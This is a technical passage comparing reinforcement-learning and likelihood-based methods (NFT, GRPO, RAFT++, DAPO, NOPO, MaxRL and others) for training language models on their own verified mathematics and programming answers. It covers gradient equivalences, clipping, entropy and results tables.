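| Question weight $\omega$ | Each of the 2 right answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers | Method with the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ (plain likelihood) | +1 | −0.33 | None in the earlier tables |
| $1-\hat p$ (NFT's default) | +0.75 | −0.25 | REINFORCE with the group average as baseline |
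| $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ | +1.73 | −0.58 | GRPO |

The default also matches Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

By Davis and Recht's argument, the gap between the two weights determines which function of the pass rate the method maximizes. For the plain likelihood, the gap is $1+p/(1-p)=1/(1-p)$, which is the slope of $-\log(1-p)$. A question with a pass rate of 0.9 therefore gets about ten times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.01, whereas rejection fine-tuning gives more weight to questions with low pass rates. This may explain why Chen and colleagues got worse results with $\omega=1$ than with either of the other weights, which performed about equally well.

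### The same gradient as GRPO

Training is strictly on-policy when the trainer makes only one update per batch before generating new answers. In that case, NFT with the third weight in the table makes exactly the same update as GRPO.

To see why, differentiate the loss for a single token. Gradient descent on the loss moves the parameters along

$$\omega\cdot\frac{1}{\rho_t}\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t\quad\text{for a right answer},$$

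$$-\,\omega\,\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\cdot\frac{1}{\max\left(\frac{1-\hat p\rho_t}{1-\hat p},\,\epsilon\right)}\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t\quad\text{for a wrong one}$$

When $\omega=\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$, the coefficients equal GRPO's advantages, which are $\omega$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for wrong ones.

Before the first update, the model is still the one that wrote the answers, so $\rho_t=1$. The implicit ratio is then $(1-\hat p)/(1-\hat p)=1$, and a floor of 1 or less doesn't change it. Both remaining fractions equal 1. GRPO's clipping has no effect because no token's probability has changed. When $\rho_t=1$, $\nabla_\theta\rho_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, so both methods move the parameters along the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability.

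Davis and Recht's result was about the average update, but this equality holds for every token in any sample of answers. Two trainers who started from the same model and used the same answers and settings would therefore get the same model after every round.

Chen and colleagues take the equality as partial support for the way GRPO normalises rewards, which its inventors adopted for practical reasons. The likelihood fixes the balance between right and wrong answers at $1-\hat p$ to $-\hat p$, as subtracting the average reward does. It does not justify dividing by the standard deviation, which comes from choosing $\omega$ to match GRPO.

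### After the first step

Some researchers train strictly on-policy. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes using GRPO with 8 or 16 answers to each of 128 questions and making only one update before generating new answers, to keep training stable and stop the model losing variety. But Chen and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 512 questions and made 16 updates before generating more, so only the first update used answers from the current model.

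The methods treat tokens differently from the second update on. The table shows how strongly each method pushes on a token's log-probability, relative to the first update, at a pass rate of 0.25. It assumes that GRPO stops pushing once a token's probability has moved 20% in the intended direction.

| Change in the token's probability | Right answer, GRPO | Right answer, NFT | Wrong answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, NFT by default | Wrong answer, NFT without the floor |
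|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On right answers, NFT behaves like supervised fine-tuning, and its updates stay equally strong as a token's probability changes. GRPO's updates are weaker for tokens that have become unlikely, and they stop abruptly once a token's probability has risen far enough. On wrong answers, NFT's updates weaken gradually as a token becomes less likely, while GRPO's stop at a limit. If a token in a wrong answer becomes more likely, default NFT and GRPO make equally strong updates.

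Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, criticise GRPO for this pattern. In their measurements, right tokens that had lost more than 20% of their probability received an average push of 0.69 on this scale, while wrong tokens that had gained more than 20% received 1.36. They object that these right tokens need more correction and that these wrong tokens can dominate an update. NFT avoids the first problem, but by default it shares the second. Both kinds of token were rare in their measurements, where the probability of more than 99% of all tokens had changed by less than 20%.

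### Other ways to limit the penalty

Researchers trained language models against unwanted text before verifiers became common. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) aimed to stop models repeating themselves. It added the loss $-\log(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid y_{<t}))$ for each unwanted token $c$, such as a word that had already appeared. A second version penalised repeated phrases in text the model had generated.

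The unlikelihood loss can't fall below zero, so it has a natural stopping point too. But it compares a token's probability with 1, rather than with the old model's probability as NFT does, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident about. That suits reducing repetition, but in a wrong solution many of the confident tokens are correct. For example, a solution that ends in 53 may correctly count 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and the loss would penalize those steps too.

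Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, keep the logarithm for right answers and use the plain probability for wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\left[r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\left[r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT) assigns a reward $r$ of 1 to right answers and −0.2 to wrong ones. The penalty for wrong answers uses a linear term, which stays bounded because a probability can't fall below zero. Liu and colleagues get this term from the approximation $\log u\approx u-1$. NFT's default floor produces the same straight line, though in NFT $u$ is the implicit ratio. RIFT doesn't need the old model's probabilities.

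Liu and colleagues had each model write eight answers per question, then trained on that fixed set of answers. RIFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on seven sets of mathematics problems from 22.5% to 37.0%, compared with 25.6% for rejection fine-tuning and 35.8% for KTO. For the 7B model, RIFT scored 48.7% and rejection fine-tuning 45.8%.

These gaps are weak evidence that training on wrong answers helps, because the rejection fine-tuning runs used a learning rate five times as high and different training software. The formula also gives reason for doubt, because the linear term's gradient shrinks in proportion to the answer's total probability, which was about $2\times10^{-14}$ in the earlier 300-token example. Applied to whole long answers as written, the penalty would hardly affect training unless the trainer rescaled it or applied it token by token. Changing the penalty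 from −0.2 to −0.8 changed average accuracy by less than one point. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it would also happen if the wrong answers contributed little.

*Rewards as Labels* treats the marks as class labels, as if the task were to sort answers into right and wrong. Each answer's score $\bar s$ is the average change in its tokens' log-probabilities since the model wrote it, and the loss is

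$$\log\left(1+\sum_{\text{right}}e^{-\bar s/\tau}\right)+\log\left(1+\sum_{\text{wrong}}e^{\bar s/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds. No answer can get a weight above $1/\tau$, however likely it becomes. With $\tau=0.5$, the counting example starts with weights of +0.67 on each right answer and −0.29 on each wrong one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhai and colleagues report an average of 52.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, against 43.1% for GRPO and 51.9% for GSPO, a stronger variant of GRPO.

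### Image models

For image models, the choice between a policy gradient and a supervised loss matters in practice. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, a network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image. Policy gradients need the probability of the finished picture, which takes a lot of computation to calculate, or a substitute for it.

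Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid the problem by applying NFT's idea to the velocities. They add noise to a finished picture, so the correct velocity $v$ is known, and minimise

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2$$

$$v_\theta^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

The score $r$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the model's own prediction and $v_\theta^-$ is its reflection across the old prediction. Fitting the reflection to a bad picture moves the model's own prediction away from that picture.

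On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the objects named in the prompt, the method raised a model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps. FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, took over 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad pictures, the reward collapsed almost at once. They note that in language models, by contrast, rejection fine-tuning remains a strong baseline, so the result can't show how much wrong answers matter for text.

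### Whether NFT is supervised learning

The case for calling NFT supervised rests on its derivation. Chen and colleagues start from a likelihood, fit it to two sets of answers and never write down an expected reward to maximise. This gives the wrong answers a proper likelihood, which Samineni and colleagues' reclassification of GRPO lacked. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work, calls NFT a supervised method on its project page and attributes the usual gap between supervised and reinforcement learning to the use of wrong answers.

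Some objections to calling this method supervised also apply to methods that are commonly called supervised. The model generates its own training data, but it also does so in rejection fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues and many others call supervised. The verifier's mark determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, but the label in an ordinary two-class classifier likewise determines whether training raises or lowers the score. Supervised learning also commonly gives some examples more weight than others.

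The default floor is a better objection. For every token in a wrong answer that has become more likely, it replaces the logarithm with a straight line, which gives the same update as a policy gradient, so default NFT no longer maximises a likelihood for those tokens. Chen and colleagues chose this setting because it worked better, so their experiments support a method derived from a likelihood more than maximum likelihood itself.

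Later papers use both labels, supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *π-StepNFT* (2026), which extends the idea to robots, calls NFT a "supervised-style alternative to policy-gradient RL". Zheng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Chen's, present DiffusionNFT as a "new online RL paradigm" that uses supervised objectives, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) also classes it as reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues describe their method as a form of RLVR, although it uses a classification loss. Conversely, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as an objective for separating right answers from wrong ones.

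The equality of the gradients can't settle this question, because it makes GRPO a likelihood method as much as it makes NFT a policy gradient. But it refutes one version of the exclusivity claim, that a policy gradient achieves something no likelihood method can match. A weighted likelihood loss produces the same model as strictly on-policy GRPO with right-or-wrong marks.

The proof doesn't extend to PPO, which can give each token its own advantage, or to GRPO with graded scores. NFT can handle a graded score by treating it as the probability that the answer is right, but GRPO's question weight then no longer divides by the scores' actual standard deviation. The proof also doesn't cover 15 of the 16 updates that Chen and colleagues made on each batch. For those updates, only experiments can show which method learns more.

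## Controlled comparisons on the same questions

Xiong's and Chen's groups each trained the same models on the same questions with several algorithms, including rejection fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning produced 77% to 88% of the best method's improvement, depending on the model. The groups disagree about why the best method did better.

### Right answers with a brake

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 questions. The researchers tuned the batch sizes and learning rate separately for each method, so no method scored lower merely because the others had better settings. They measured accuracy on three sets of test problems, averaging over 16 answers per problem. They left out the AIME because its 30 problems gave very noisy results. The scores have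 no error bars.

| Training | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE, marks of +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

On the Qwen model, RAFT did as well as PPO, even though PPO also learns from wrong answers and assigns credit to each token separately. RAFT scored four points below GRPO. RAFT++, which also trains only on correct answers, closed nearly all of that gap.

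RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO. It multiplies each token's update by the importance ratio, the factor by which the token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answer. It also clips this ratio, as GRPO does, here with a normal limit of a 20% rise.

Suppose a token in a right answer has doubled in probability since the model wrote it. RAFT still pushes it up with the original strength. Adding only the importance ratio would double the push, so the tokens that had gained most would also gain fastest. RAFT++ adds both the ratio and clipping, which reduces the push to zero. The methods with weaker pushes in this example got better results, with RAFT++ first, RAFT second and the ratio without clipping last. The benefit therefore seems to come from clipping, which limits how far a model can train on one batch of its own right answers before it has to write new ones.

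RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy, which fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO in both models. A model with low entropy tends to write much the same solution every time, so it can learn little from its new answers.

They tested this explanation on the Llama model by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. The limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the 20% limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% cannot reach it because its probability would have to exceed 100%. With the looser limit, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

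### Questions with no right answers

Learning from mistakes didn't reliably help REINFORCE, which beat RAFT by 1.6 points on the Qwen model but lost to it by 1.7 points on the Llama model. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the problem was the questions the model got wrong every time. If all eight answers to the counting question were wrong, REINFORCE with marks of +1 and −1 would make all eight less likely, with no right answer to make more likely. GRPO ignores such questions.

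To test this, Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with several modified versions of REINFORCE and compared pass rates on the training questions. Dropping the questions the model answered wrong on every try brought the largest improvement. Dropping those it answered right on every try did little by itself, but dropping both kinds raised the pass rate slightly further and kept entropy steadier. This last version, called Reinforce-Rej, scored about the same as GRPO on both models. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mostly from ignoring questions with no right answers.

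One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer to an all-wrong question a weight of zero, so it should have helped about as much as dropping those questions. But it did not improve the pass rate, and the model drifted further from its starting point. The finding also depends on the marks used for right and wrong answers. With 1 for right, 0 for wrong and no baseline, all-wrong questions would have no effect on REINFORCE.

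### An experiment without clipping

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, found that GRPO works just as well without clipping. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 problems from GSM8K, with eight answers per problem, updating about a tenth of the parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems in English. For the Llama model before this training, the paper reports an average of 13.4%, but the five scores average 17.2%.

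| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO without the ratio and clipping | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| REINFORCE, raw rewards | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

This need not contradict the result from Xiong and colleagues, who trained on right answers alone and removed clipping but kept the importance ratio. Carrino and colleagues removed both clipping and the importance ratio, but they also trained on wrong answers. Penalties on wrong answers may provide a restraint that must come from clipping when a model trains only on right answers. That would explain both results, but neither experiment tests it directly.

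Removing the negative advantages hurt all three models, though the Llama model lost only 0.3 points. The smallest model collapsed within 20 steps under both this version of GRPO and RAFT, and began to write extremely short answers. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable.

Their reward makes the collapse weaker evidence than it looks. It gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for using the required format, and their RAFT trained on the highest-scoring answer to every question. When all eight answers to a question were wrong, RAFT could therefore train on a wrong answer that had the right format. Rejection fine-tuning, as usually defined, skips such questions. The smaller Qwen model fails more often, so it would have trained on more of these wrong answers, which may be why only it collapsed.

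The two papers also use "REINFORCE" for different algorithms. Carrino and colleagues used raw rewards, which were never negative, so their version never pushed an answer's probability down. Xiong and colleagues' version gave every wrong answer a weight of −1. Both versions did badly in some cases, apparently for different reasons.

### A likelihood method against a policy gradient

Chen and colleagues' own comparison of NFT with DAPO is the closest test of a policy gradient against a likelihood method that also uses wrong answers. DAPO is a version of GRPO that replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and raises the upper clipping limit to 28%. Chen and colleagues used the same training questions and software for every method and made about 5,000 updates in most runs. They repeated each 7B experiment three or four times. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of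 mathematics problems, with RFT standing for rejection fine-tuning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| RFT | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9% | – |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.8% | – |
| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

NFT led DAPO by 0.5 points on the smaller model and trailed it by 0.7 on the larger one, so neither has a consistent advantage. The settings differed at 32B, where DAPO could write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, twice NFT's limit. It also used a penalty for overlong answers, which Chen and colleagues removed from NFT so that answers were marked only right or wrong.

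NFT's 2.2-point lead over GRPO is less informative, because GRPO did not replace the questions that gave it nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues compensated by running GRPO for more than 580 rounds instead of 320, which took about the same time. They otherwise kept DAPO's techniques in GRPO, so the 1.7-point gap between GRPO and DAPO roughly measures the benefit of replacing those questions.

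Chen and colleagues estimate that at 32B, right answers alone account for 80% of the best model's gain. Their final scores put the share slightly lower, since RFT gained 23.2 points, which is 78% of NFT's 29.6 and 77% of DAPO's 30.3. At 7B, RFT achieved 83% of NFT's gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more in larger models, perhaps because those models already memorise well enough. But only the 7B model had specialised mathematical training, so size may not be the reason.

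Attributing the remaining fifth to wrong answers assumes that RFT and NFT were otherwise alike. But RFT weighted all questions equally, while NFT by default gives hard questions more weight. By Davis and Recht's argument, this difference doesn't change the average first update, because the gap between the weights on right and wrong answers is the same in both methods. But Chen and colleagues tried different question weights with both methods and found that favouring hard questions helped, so RFT would probably have done better with a different weighting.

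Some rankings also reverse from one test to another, which the averages don't show. At 7B, RFT had the highest score of any method on the 2024 AIME (33.7%) but the lowest of any trained model on the 2025 AIME (13.4%). Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues separated the two kinds of feedback by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its right answers and another on only its wrong ones, using the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They gave right answers a weight of +1 and wrong answers −1.

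In theory, the two copies should learn the same thing, because the average update depends only on the difference between the two weights. If the results differ, it must be because that update is estimated from a few samples or because several updates are made on each batch.

The differences were large, especially in pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 answers is right. Zhu and colleagues propose Weighted REINFORCE, which uses both right and wrong answers but gives right ones a weight of only 0.1.

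| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
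| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

A model that never trained on a right answer came within one point of the best single-attempt score on MATH. The model trained only on right answers had the best single-attempt scores on the AIME and the AMC, another school competition, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model on all three tests. The gap on the AIME was one problem, so the larger gap on MATH is better evidence.

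Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly when the model trained on right answers only, stayed close to the original model's level when it trained on wrong answers only, and fell gradually under PPO and GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at individual tokens. Suppose the model's next word is "so" with probability 0.6, "but" with 0.3 and "then" with 0.1. If an answer containing "so" is wrong, the update lowers the score for "so" and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so "but" gains three times as much as "then". If an answer containing "but" is right, the update raises the score for "but" and lowers the other two, even if one of them would also have led to a right answer.

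Random sampling can reduce variety even when the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose it always solves the counting question, using each of two derivations half the time. If a batch of eight answers happens to contain five of one derivation and three of the other, training on right answers makes the first more likely, so it will probably be more common in the next batch too. Such imbalances can build up until the model uses only one derivation. Because every answer is right, neither training on wrong answers nor GRPO makes any update on this question.

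Chen and colleagues likewise found that entropy fell under RFT, but it rose under NFT and DAPO. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, entropy fell under GRPO and PPO. Training on wrong answers therefore helps preserve variety but does not guarantee it, and other settings also affect it.

Training on right answers failed more clearly with Qwen3-4B. This model can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Training on wrong answers raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores when reasoning at length. Training on right answers brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and the AMC. This case is unusual because the model already had a better method that its direct mode did not use, and training on right answers reinforced the way it was already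 answering.

Zhu and colleagues report that when they trained on wrong answers alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Weighted REINFORCE did not show this decline, so even a small weight on right answers seems to stabilise training.

### When acceptance proves little

Some verifiers, such as a short set of tests for a program, are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this on answers from Qwen3-4B. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 21% to 65% were wrong, depending on the problem set. When the model checked its own mathematics for errors, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted.

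Their method, NOPO, therefore never raises the probability of an accepted answer directly. For each rejected answer it minimises

$$\omega\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The push on an answer weakens as its probability falls below the reference model's, so the penalty can't grow without limit. The weight $\omega$ is the share of answers to the question that the verifier accepted. If it accepts two of eight, $\omega$ is 0.25, and if it rejects all eight, $\omega$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

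The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming problems on which 21% of the accepted programs were wrong before training.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO did far better than GRPO with many attempts but trailed it by ten points at pass@1. GRPO's lead there shows that accepted answers are still worth learning from when a fifth of them are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the untrained model's. After training on CodeContests, NOPO also kept its advantage with many attempts on three other sets of programming problems, averaging 29.5% at pass@16, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

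NOPO also needs rejected answers to learn from. When Qwen3-8B checked its own mathematics, it rejected only 9% of its wrong answers. This was the only one of the ten cases in which another method, GRPO, had a higher pass@16 than NOPO.

When Xu and colleagues removed the weight $\omega$, results got worse both on the training problems and on other problem sets. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that questions with only wrong answers do harm, and extends it to programming and a different loss. NOPO therefore isn't purely negative, because the number of accepted answers determines how much the rejected ones count.

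### Giving hard questions more weight

Two methods that learn from wrong answers can still give very different results if they weight questions differently. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares GRPO with MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight and easy ones less. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question and 1,000 updates. They made only one update per batch, so that clipping and old answers could not affect the comparison.

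On four sets of test problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. With many attempts per problem, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, while GRPO often did worse than the untrained model.

Tajwar and colleagues describe this as a gain of up to 20 times in "test-time scaling efficiency". MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, so 20 is the best case, rounded up. The gain also depends on a perfect verifier that recognises a right answer whenever one appears. Proof checkers come close, but someone solving a competition problem normally has no answer key. A user who takes the model's first answer gets only the improvement in pass@1.

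Smaller experiments suggest that the advantage grows with the amount of training. On a million computer-generated mazes, a tiny model trained by MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than one trained by GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters went through the same questions up to 50 times. GRPO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 passes and lost less variety.

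For one update on fresh answers, MaxRL weights questions almost exactly as rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method, does. GRPO's weaker results with many attempts therefore can't be due to a lack of wrong answers, and this weighting did better than GRPO's. But MaxRL's baseline gives wrong answers negative weights, so its success doesn't show that rejection fine-tuning would have kept the same variety.

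### Wrong answers or better filtering

Chen and colleagues argue that rejection fine-tuning performs worse than reinforcement learning largely because it ignores wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues place more importance on choosing which answers and questions to train on, and they also found a large benefit from clipping. The two sets of results can be compared because both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they used different training questions and tests.

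| Change | Gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Adding the ratio and clipping to right-answer training (RAFT to RAFT++) | 3.8 points |
| Then using wrong answers as well (RAFT++ to GRPO) | 0.2 points |
| Using wrong answers without first adding clipping (RFT to NFT) | 3.4 points |
| Replacing questions that give no signal (GRPO to DAPO) | 1.7 points |

Chen and colleagues' RFT does not clip updates on right answers, so it corresponds to RAFT rather than RAFT++. Clipping should matter most when a model is updated many times on the same batch, and they made 16 updates on each. Some of the 3.4 points they attribute to training on wrong answers might therefore disappear if RFT used the same clipping as RAFT++. The evidence that training on wrong answers is essential for single-attempt accuracy is weak.

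The case for training on wrong answers is stronger when variety matters. RAFT++ had levelled off while GRPO was still improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap of 0.2 points. With 256 attempts on MATH, the model trained on right answers alone was 4.3 points behind GRPO and 5.7 behind the model trained on wrong answers alone. Clipping and training on wrong answers may partly have the same effect, since both stop a model from concentrating too quickly on the solutions it is already most likely to produce.

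On either reading, the policy gradient matters little. Methods that use wrong answers do about equally well whether they start from a likelihood, as NFT does, or from an expected reward, as DAPO does. REINFORCE and PPO sometimes do no better than RAFT.

These conclusions rest on a narrow set of experiments. Most used mathematics problems with a single final answer, and most used Qwen models, which already had strong mathematical skills before this training. The Llama results support the same conclusions, but they come from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest model in any of the comparisons has 32 billion. Few experiments were repeated. Chen and colleagues ran each 7B experiment three or four times, but Xiong and colleagues' 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO has no error bar, so another run could easily reverse it. A more direct test would train RAFT++ and NFT on the same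 questions, with the same question weights, long enough to see whether RAFT++ falls behind.

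## Experiments on what reinforcement learning is said to add

When every method trains on the model's own answers, a policy gradient has no consistent lead over a likelihood loss. The belief that reinforcement learning is special comes largely from experiments that compare it with supervised fine-tuning on text the model did not generate. These experiments change both the loss and the source of the training text, so either could explain the result. Separating the two effects requires training another model by supervised fine-tuning on its own verified answers.

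Three claims about reinforcement learning rest mainly on experiments of this kind: that it generalises where supervised fine-tuning memorises, that it makes a model forget less, and that it gives a model new abilities.

### Generalising and memorising

The slogan for the first claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In one task, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a three, a six and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

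In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It learns with compass directions such as "northeast" but has to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests change the colour of the cards or move the walk to new cities.

Chu and colleagues first gave every model some supervised fine-tuning. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives scores under the changed conditions.

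| Change between training and test | Starting model | After PPO | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

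The direction is the same in all six rows, though the gains from PPO on the new card values are small. The last row is based on only 18 routes, so its scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes.

The supervised model learned from expert responses and the PPO model from its own attempts, so the design doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text's source. The PPO model also practiced revising its answers. After a wrong answer, it received a verbal explanation of the failure from the verifier and could try again, up to five times in the card game, while the supervised examples were all single exchanges with no revision. The extra attempts mattered, because PPO's gain under the new card rule was 5.99 points when training allowed ten attempts and 0.48 when it allowed one. The rewards also distinguished between kinds of failure, from −1 for a legal equation with the wrong total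 to −3 for most illegal ones, so they carried more information than right-or-wrong marks.

Chu and colleagues tested whether their data caused the memorisation. They fine-tuned a model on examples whose prompts contained earlier errors and the verifier's messages, and its score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that supervised training itself causes memorisation. But that experiment changed the prompts and did not train the model on its own accepted equations.

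In their experiments, PPO also needed supervised fine-tuning to succeed. Without it, the original model's answers rambled so much that every PPO run failed. Too much fine-tuning was also harmful, because PPO could not rescue a model that had badly overfitted to the training rule.

### Changing the loss and the source separately

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the reweighted supervised loss described earlier, makes it possible to compare the two factors. Wu and colleagues applied it both to demonstrations and to a model's own answers. For the latter, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and they kept the correct ones, about 140,000. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

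| Training text | Ordinary supervised loss | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| The model's own right answers | 24.0% | 35.4% |

The model scored 15.9% before training, 28.7% after PPO and 32.0% after GRPO. Training on the model's own answers instead of demonstrations added 6 points with the ordinary loss and about 4 with the new loss. Switching to the new loss added more than 11 points, whether the model trained on demonstrations or its own answers. A supervised method using a fixed batch of answers achieved the best score.

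These comparisons have confounds. The model's own answers outnumbered the demonstrations, and the supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the policy-gradient runs. Rejection fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on right answers, achieved only half of GRPO's gain, compared with more than three quarters in the previous section's experiments. One likely reason is that it trained on a single batch of answers from the original model and none from the improved model. The tests also used new mathematics problems rather than new rules, so they don't directly contradict the card game results.

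Wu and colleagues' policy-gradient derivation does not explain their method's success very well. The version that follows the derivation exactly weights each whole answer by its probability, and it scored 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model. Only the version that weights each token by its probability helped. The benefit may therefore come from putting less weight on low-probability tokens rather than from making supervised learning resemble reinforcement learning.

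That can lower accuracy when the unlikely tokens are the ones the model needs to learn. On a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

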